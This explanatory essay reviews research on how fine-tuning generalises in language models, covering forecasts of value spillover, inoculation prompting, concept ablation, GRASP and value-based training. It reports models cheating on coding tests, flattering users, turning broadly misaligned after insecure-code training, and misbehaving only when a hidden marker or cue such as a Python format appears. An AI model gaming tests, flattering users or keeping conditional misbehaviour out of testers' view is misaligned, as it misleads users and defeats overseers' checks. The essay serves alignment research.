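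To measure the effects, Liu and colleagues wrote 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. Let a be how strongly a model's actions favour a particular value before training, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a′ the figure afterwards. The generalisation score is

(a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the figure rises, and (a′ − a) / a if it falls.

If training on honesty raises a model's score for fairness from 0.6 to 0.8, the generalisation score is 0.5, because that is half of the possible improvement. A fall from 0.6 to 0.3 gives −0.5.

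Liu and colleagues found that the similarity between two values' descriptions barely predicted whether training a model on one would promote the other (rank correlation 0.05). They measured similarity with a standard program that turns sentences into lists of numbers. Comparing examples of behaviour gave better predictions, even with the same program. For each value, they had a model write responses that supported it and responses that opposed it, then compared these differences across values.

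The best forecasts came from the model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes text. For each value, the researchers averaged the activations for the supporting responses and subtracted the average for the opposing ones. They counted two values as similar if the resulting differences pointed in similar directions. The best of these methods used the model before it was trained on the value and reached a correlation of 0.45.

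Part of the remaining error comes from treating similarity as the same in both directions. Liu and colleagues estimate that this alone would limit the correlation to about 0.89. That limit is on the high side, because they compared each effect with an average that included the effect itself. Even so, most of the error must have other causes.

The figure of 0.05 doesn't show that people would forecast badly, since a program that compares sentences is a poor substitute for a person who thinks about what a value involves. Liu and colleagues also didn't ask people for forecasts, but their results suggest that researchers who do should show people examples of each value in use as well as its name and description.

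Liu and colleagues came slightly closer to testing human ideas by comparing three ways to group values. They grouped them by activations, by the similarity of their descriptions, and by 16 categories based on theories of human values, then checked whether training on values in the same group had similar effects. The grouping by activations scored 2.61 standard deviations above chance, the theory-based categories 1.62 and the descriptions 0.95. However, a language model had assigned the values to the theory-based categories.

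The activations also helped predict what happens when a model learns several values at once. The researchers trained one model separately on 64 different sets of six values, then inserted a response that violated those values into the resulting models' conversations. Models whose six values had more similar activations were more likely to return to them afterwards (ρ = 0.43). Similarity between the descriptions was not significantly related to whether models returned to their values.

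### Forecasts from the training data

Developers can usually read the training examples, so they have more to go on than the name of a trait. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of over 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would noticeably increase a given kind of failure, such as deception or sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery). They measured each failure with 200 multiple-choice questions. The failure increased in about 22 per cent of the test cases, which used new datasets and stronger models.

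The forecasters were language models. When asked directly, 17 leading models did little better than chance. Given one case where the failure increased and one where it didn't, they ranked the two correctly between 48 and 65 per cent of the time. A system designed for the task managed 80 per cent. It combines four numbers in a simple formula:

- how often this kind of failure increased in earlier training runs
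- how coherently the data push the model towards this failure
- how strongly the data push the model towards whichever failure they encourage most
- how often the model already failed in this way before training

An AI auditor reads the dataset to help produce the second and third numbers. Of these two, the formula relies almost entirely on the strongest push towards any kind of failure, and hardly at all on the push towards the failure in question. This fits with emergent misalignment, where the topic of the training data is a poor guide to where the model will misbehave.

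The past frequencies matter too, and a forecaster who reads only the data doesn't have them. When Chen and colleagues gave all four numbers to GPT-5.6 Sol, it ranked cases nearly as well as the formula did, although its probabilities were less accurate. The poor results of direct questioning may therefore reflect missing information more than poor reasoning. If so, human forecasters would probably also need a record of earlier training runs. These results cover only small datasets of 1,000 examples, and a model's multiple-choice answers may not match its behaviour in conversation.

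Some effects of training are hard to find by reading the data. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) reports tests in which checks of the data's keywords and meaning predicted no effect. In one of these tests, the measured rate of the unintended behaviour after training was 63.4 per cent. A method that uses the model's internal representations predicted 23.2 per cent, which is enough to warn a developer about the behaviour but far below the measured rate.

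Language models are better at forecasting some other results of training. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) asked five models how proposed changes to machine-learning programs would affect the programs' scores. Claude Opus 5.5 got the direction right for 82 per cent of the changes, compared with 64 per cent for spillover between traits. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but the poor forecasts of spillover don't seem to come from a general inability to predict experimental results.

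Forecasting becomes much easier once someone has trained the model and measured its behaviour in one area. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models to give unsafe advice on one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often they gave unsafe advice on others, such as home repairs. For each pair of subjects, the results lay close to a line:

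Φ⁻¹(rate on the new subject) ≈ c + m × Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. With invented values of c = −0.5 and m = 0.6, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 50 per cent of the time would give unsafe home-repair advice 31 per cent of the time. If the medical rate rose to 84 per cent, the home-repair rate would rise to 54 per cent.

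The line was often similar for different models. When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted it to four models and used it to predict the fifth, it typically explained 67 per cent of the variation in unsafe advice and 94 per cent of the variation in sycophancy. There were exceptions, such as a model trained on extreme sports whose unsafe medical advice increased far less steeply than the line for the others would suggest. A developer can therefore use the line to test fewer subjects, but only after training the model and measuring its behaviour on the first subject.

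## Experiments that steer language models towards the intended generalisation

Developers who can't predict how training will generalise can still choose the generalisation they want and design the training to encourage it. Researchers have done this by adding instructions to the training examples, removing parts of a model's internal activity, and giving the model the values and reasons behind the examples. They usually compare the result with a model trained on the same data in the ordinary way, so they can tell whether the intervention changed how the model generalised. The model's behaviour on untested kinds of prompt remains unknown, and several apparent successes failed when researchers tried new ones.

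### Inoculation prompting

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on Spanish, all-capitals answers to maths questions. A model trained on these answers normally uses both Spanish and capitals on unrelated questions too. A developer who wants only the capitals can use inoculation prompting, which leaves the answers unchanged but adds an instruction asking for the unwanted trait, here "You always speak in Spanish", to every training example. When Tan and colleagues removed the instruction and asked unrelated questions, the model answered in English, still often in capitals. When the training instruction asked for capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish without capitals. The answers don't indicate which trait is unwanted, so the difference came entirely from which trait a person chose to mention in the instruction.

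Tan and colleagues think the instruction works by making the trait less surprising. Suppose a model must begin its answer in either Spanish or English, and the probability that it chooses Spanish is 0.01 without the instruction and 0.95 with it (invented figures). If the training answer is in Spanish, the usual procedure pushes the model towards Spanish with a strength proportional to one minus that probability. The push is about twenty times weaker with the instruction (0.05 compared with 0.99), so training does much less to make the model speak Spanish in general.

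To test this explanation, they first taught a small model that someone called Bob speaks Spanish. "You are Bob" then worked about as well as the explicit instruction, though it had not worked before this training. The same test with Alice, who writes in capitals, gave a weaker result.

The method also reduced emergent misalignment. Models fine-tuned on insecure code with the training instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" misbehaved much less on other subjects, but still wrote insecure code. An instruction with similar wording that didn't mention flawed code did not reduce this misbehaviour, so the meaning of the instruction mattered.

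Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tried the method on four kinds of flawed data. In one, restaurant reviews that mentioned ambience always had a score of 3 or 4, and all other reviews had a score of 0, 1 or 2. They then tested the model on reviews with the opposite pattern. The best instruction, which told the model during training to expect higher scores for ambience, recovered most of the accuracy lost because of the coincidence. The other datasets contained code that passed only the visible test, praise for users' maths answers, and rude replies from Reddit. In all four settings, the best instructions did better than normal training followed by a warning at the time of use.

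The method relies on the developer's judgement to describe the unwanted behaviour. It works much less well if the description is wrong, for example when the instruction for the restaurant reviews mentioned food or shoe size instead of ambience. An incomplete description can also fail. Tan and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when the user's message contained a certain marker, and the marker then triggered misbehaviour on other subjects. Calling the assistant evil during training did little to prevent this. Saying that it was evil only when an unusual marker appeared worked much better, even without identifying the marker.

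Small differences in wording can matter too. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" made a model much less likely to agree with users' wrong answers, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" removed much of the benefit. Wichers and colleagues suggest trying several instructions on the model before training and choosing the one that produces the most unwanted behaviour. In four of five cases, the amount of unwanted behaviour predicted how well an instruction would inoculate, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth, no instruction made the model cheat on coding problems before training, yet the instructions still reduced cheating when used in training. They may have made cheating answers more probable, but not probable enough to appear.

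As a side effect, inoculation made two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested more likely to misbehave when asked to, and one of these also complied more with other harmful requests.

### Misbehaviour that returns with certain prompts

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested inoculated models under a wider range of prompts. They trained eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction. These models gave misaligned answers when later given harmless instructions such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same instructions had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on copies trained on secure code.

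Another test used the 90 innocuous facts that had led a model to identify as Hitler. The questions about him asked for answers in an unusual format, and the model took on his identity only when a question used that format. When asked for their name in that format, models trained without inoculation claimed to be Hitler 31 per cent of the time. Dubiński and colleagues then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Nine of them rarely or never claimed to be Hitler without an instruction, but almost always did when given the training instruction again. Some also did so when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters". A different training instruction, about answering as a well-known person from the twentieth century might, worked better, and models trained with it claimed to be Hitler only when given very similar prompts.

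The instruction raises the original problem of generalisation again. If every bad example comes with the same sentence, the data fit "misbehave after this exact sentence", "misbehave after any sentence about role-playing" and "misbehave after any instruction at all". The developer has correctly identified the unwanted trait, but hasn't told the model which instructions the trait should be limited to. Adding examples of good behaviour under other instructions might narrow the possibilities, as moving the coin did in CoinRun, though someone would have to think of the right instructions.

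Dubiński and colleagues found less misalignment when a model trained on answers it had written itself. They trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction asking for wrong answers. When they repeated that instruction in the test, the model gave misaligned answers to other questions about 12 per cent of the time after training on its own answers and 22 per cent after training on another model's. After training on its own answers, it showed no misalignment under similar or opposite instructions. Training on self-written answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B.

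Most reinforcement learning uses a model's own answers, so it might avoid some of this trouble. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes two small models trained by reinforcement learning with an inoculation instruction. They cheated nearly 100 per cent of the time in training, but almost never after the researchers removed the instruction. However, this result only compares behaviour with and without the instruction. The models in *Conditional misalignment* could behave well when the instruction was absent and still misbehave after a sentence that resembled it.

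### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Developers can also intervene in a model's activations. A direction is a particular pattern across these numbers, and some directions correspond to recognisable concepts. In concept ablation fine-tuning, which Helena Casademunt and her colleagues introduced in 2025, somebody looks at the texts that activate a direction most strongly and decides whether its concept belongs to the task. If it doesn't, training proceeds with that direction removed, so the model can't learn to rely on it. For activations h and a direction u of length one, the removal is

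h′ = h − (h · u)u.

If h is (3, 4) and the unwanted direction is (0, 1), the result is (3, 0).

In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) compare this method with their own method, GRASP. The table shows results for a coding model with 32 billion weights, fine-tuned on insecure code. The intended skill is writing insecure code, and the unwanted generalisation is misbehaviour on other subjects. One version of concept ablation finds candidate directions using principal component analysis (PCA), which identifies the patterns that vary most. The other uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

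| Training | Misaligned answers elsewhere | Insecure code on coding problems |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| Concept ablation, PCA | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| Concept ablation, sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| GRASP | 0.0% | 92.3% |

Before fine-tuning, the model wrote insecure code on 39.9 per cent of these problems. Concept ablation therefore kept between 83 and 88 per cent of what ordinary fine-tuning taught, and GRASP kept 97 per cent. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues took the figures for concept ablation from the original paper, so the rows don't come from one experiment. The first column leaves out incoherent answers, and with those included, the rate for ordinary fine-tuning is 59.1 per cent.

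GRASP fine-tunes the model once in the ordinary way, finds the strongest single pattern in how the weights changed, and then starts again, blocking any further change along that pattern, so nobody has to label directions. The idea is that an unwanted persona is the same in every example, while the task varies because code can be insecure in many ways. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also object to removing a concept, because the model may already use it for legitimate purposes. GRASP only prevents the model from relying on it more.

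This still requires human judgement. In the dataset of capitalised Spanish answers, both traits appear in every example, so the strongest pattern could reflect either trait or a mixture of both. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest that developers inspect the patterns before deciding whether to block them. In one test, they fine-tuned a small model on financial advice from Reddit, 70 per cent of it from posts classified as right-leaning. The probability of a right-leaning answer on subjects such as immigration rose from 0.34 to 0.47, but only to 0.40 with GRASP. The researchers had decided that this political drift was unwanted, but another developer might have wanted to keep it.

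Blocking a correctly labelled direction may also not be enough to prevent misalignment. The researchers blocked a direction they had found by comparing aligned with misaligned answers. After one pass through the training data, 0.6 per cent of answers were misaligned, but after two passes 3.3 per cent were, apparently because the model had come to represent the same persona along other directions.

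Removing a feature because of a wrong label can do more harm than leaving the model alone, as a medical experiment shows most clearly. In *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, Mu and Chen (2026) trained small models to predict from hospital discharge notes whether a patient would die within 30 days. Such notes contain templates, separators and other formatting that may be associated with death in one hospital's records but not elsewhere. Predictions improved when Mu and Chen removed internal features that represented formatting, but got worse when they instead removed the same number of features related to mortality.

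A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, made these judgements, labelling each feature three times. Mu and Chen removed a feature only if it was labelled a formatting artefact unrelated to mortality all three times. Three labels from the same model can share a mistake, and no clinicians checked them. The method improved how well the model ranked patients by risk in five of eight comparisons with ordinary fine-tuning, and made it slightly worse in the other three. The main reason for removing the formatting was to help the model work at hospitals with different templates, but the study doesn't test this because all the notes came from one institution.

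### Training on values and the reasons for them

Inoculation and ablation both require someone to identify what is unwanted. Developers can instead describe what they want and explain why. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution set out how each company's models should behave. In its constitution, Anthropic says it generally prefers good values and judgement to strict rules, and tries to explain the rules it does impose. One of its arguments is that a model might generalise badly from a strict rule. If a model always has to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this doesn't help the person, it might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the user.

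Examples alone can't rule out the lesson "avoid blame", because recommending a doctor usually fits both that and "look after the user". The two call for different responses only in unusual cases, such as when the user has already seen every doctor available. A stated reason could make the model favour looking after the user, much as people's knowledge of dogs makes them prefer the wolf rule to the snow rule. This works only if the model connects the explanation with its own behaviour rather than just learning to repeat it.

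A control in the original research on emergent misalignment provides some evidence that the reason given for a behaviour affects how a model generalises from it. Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but changed the users' requests to ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Models trained on this data didn't become broadly misaligned in standard tests. Dubiński and colleagues repeated this with GPT-4.1 and put the test questions in a similar teaching context. In that context, 7.1 per cent of the answers were misaligned, compared with almost none from copies trained on secure code, so some of the harmful generalisation remained. A reason in a user's request is also different from a document about the model's own values.

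Liu and colleagues cite several recent papers, including one by Li and others (2026), that found models were more robustly aligned after training on large amounts of synthetic text before the usual assistant training. They also cite Kutasov and others (2026) for the related approach of fine-tuning on synthetic data to improve generalisation. In their own experiments on values from Anthropic's constitution, Liu and colleagues used a procedure from Li's group. For each value, they generated 5,000 prompts, had a model answer them in line with the value, and discarded answers that didn't follow it. Training on the remaining answers consistently moved models towards the chosen value.

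These experiments don't compare values explained with reasons to rules given without them, so they can't show whether reasons help. A fair test would train one model on examples with reasons, another on the same examples with rules but no reasons, and a third on the same examples with irrelevant text of equal length. The third would show whether extra text alone was enough to help. The test questions would need to include cases where following the rule defeats its purpose, since training on reasons and training on rules should give similar results elsewhere.

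In this approach, the people who write the document judge how a model should generalise. According to Liu and colleagues, leading companies make most of these decisions through internal philosophical discussion. A bad reason could do more damage than a bad rule because it applies to more cases. For example, a rule against explaining how to pick locks affects questions about locks, but "never provide information that someone could misuse" would also rule out much of chemistry.

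Training a model towards even a well-chosen value can have unwanted effects that a developer would have no reason to expect from the value's description. Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Ibrahim and others that training models to be more empathetic can make them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. Hunter and colleagues found that training for virtue ethics, which emphasises good character, raised spitefulness in all three of their models.

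### Fitting models to the range of human answers

Instead of having a few people write down values, a developer could train a model on many people's answers. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, did this with Llama-3.2 1B, a small language model. The aim was to match how people's answers were distributed, not just the most common answer. When Americans were asked what priority the government should give to spending more on education, 53.8 per cent chose "a top priority", 34.0 per cent "important", 8.2 per cent "lower" and 3.9 per cent "should not be done". Training minimises

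−Σ P(answer) × log Q(answer),

where P is the share of people who gave an answer and Q is the model's probability for it. The sum is smallest when the two distributions are identical.

The first dataset contained 1,506 opinion-poll questions. On questions it hadn't trained on, the fine-tuned model came closer to people's answers than the original did, with an average distance of 0.13 across the dataset, compared with 0.22. Making the original model less confident by the same amount on every question reduced its distance to 0.17. Jo also trained the model on one topic at a time and tested it on others. Its answers improved for almost every pair of topics, and training on politics particularly helped with questions about trust in institutions.

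The same training damaged the model's general knowledge. Its scores fell in almost all of the 15 subjects that Jo reports from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. A second version, trained on survey answers from the game show *Family Feud*, improved on MMLU but got worse at creative writing. It stopped too early in about a third of its short stories, and it consistently gave the set-up of a joke without the punchline.

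The format of the training data, more than the human judgements in it, may have caused these losses. The poll data taught the model to answer with a single letter, and Jo suspects that this confused it about the letters in MMLU. The *Family Feud* answers were only a few words long, so the model may have learned to stop early whatever the question. A control could use the same questions and formats with made-up percentages. If it produced the same losses, the format would be the cause, and mixing ordinary conversations into the training data might prevent them. The experiments also used only one small model, so Jo's conclusion that the effects of such training are inherently unpredictable goes further than the evidence.

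Matching the spread of people's answers preserves disagreement, which matters for questions of meaning. But on a factual question, it would teach the model people's mistakes in proportion to how common they are.

### From small experiments to deployed models

Most of these experiments used models much smaller than the leading ones, or narrow datasets in which every example had the same flaw. Hunter and colleagues cite a warning from Minder and others (2026) that narrowly fine-tuned models may be poor stand-ins for models with more general training. A company's training data would normally contain a small number of bad examples among many good ones, and the good ones might prevent emergent misalignment.

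Dubiński and colleagues tested this by combining insecure code with harmless conversations. The table shows how often GPT-4o then gave misaligned answers to general questions. For the last column, the researchers told the model to write its answers as Python code, which resembles the insecure-code data.

| Training data | Ordinary format | Python format |
|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless conversations | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
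| 90% insecure code, 10% harmless conversations | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code first, then 10,000 harmless conversations | near zero | 0.4% |

Mixing harmless conversations into the training data hid the misbehaviour almost completely in ordinary tests but did not remove it. Training on them afterwards worked much better, though a little misbehaviour remained. The topic of a conversation can also be the cue that triggers misbehaviour. After training on a set of recipes, 20 per cent of them for poisonous fish dishes, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7 per cent of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, and none to a user who was bored on a road trip.

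Both the benefit of inoculation prompting and the danger of behaviour that depends on hidden conditions probably extend beyond small experiments. Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in the reinforcement learning of its production models. They cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and others, which found that the method substantially reduced emergent misalignment in that kind of training. The same study found that after further training meant to make it behave well, a model remained misaligned only in certain contexts. Hunter and colleagues cite work by Murray and others (2026) showing that accidental links between format and content in training data can cause surprising behaviour in finished models.

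The percentages are much less likely to carry over. Dubiński and colleagues found large differences between models trained in the same way except for random variation. With the instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never claimed to be Hitler and others did so 90 per cent of the time. A developer who trains a large model only once can't tell from such results where in that range it will fall, and has to test that model directly.

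Such a test has to include the right cues. Dubiński and colleagues knew to ask for Python or mention fishing because they knew what was in the training data. An outside evaluator who hasn't seen a company's data would have to guess the cues, and the company may not know every coincidental pattern in its data either.
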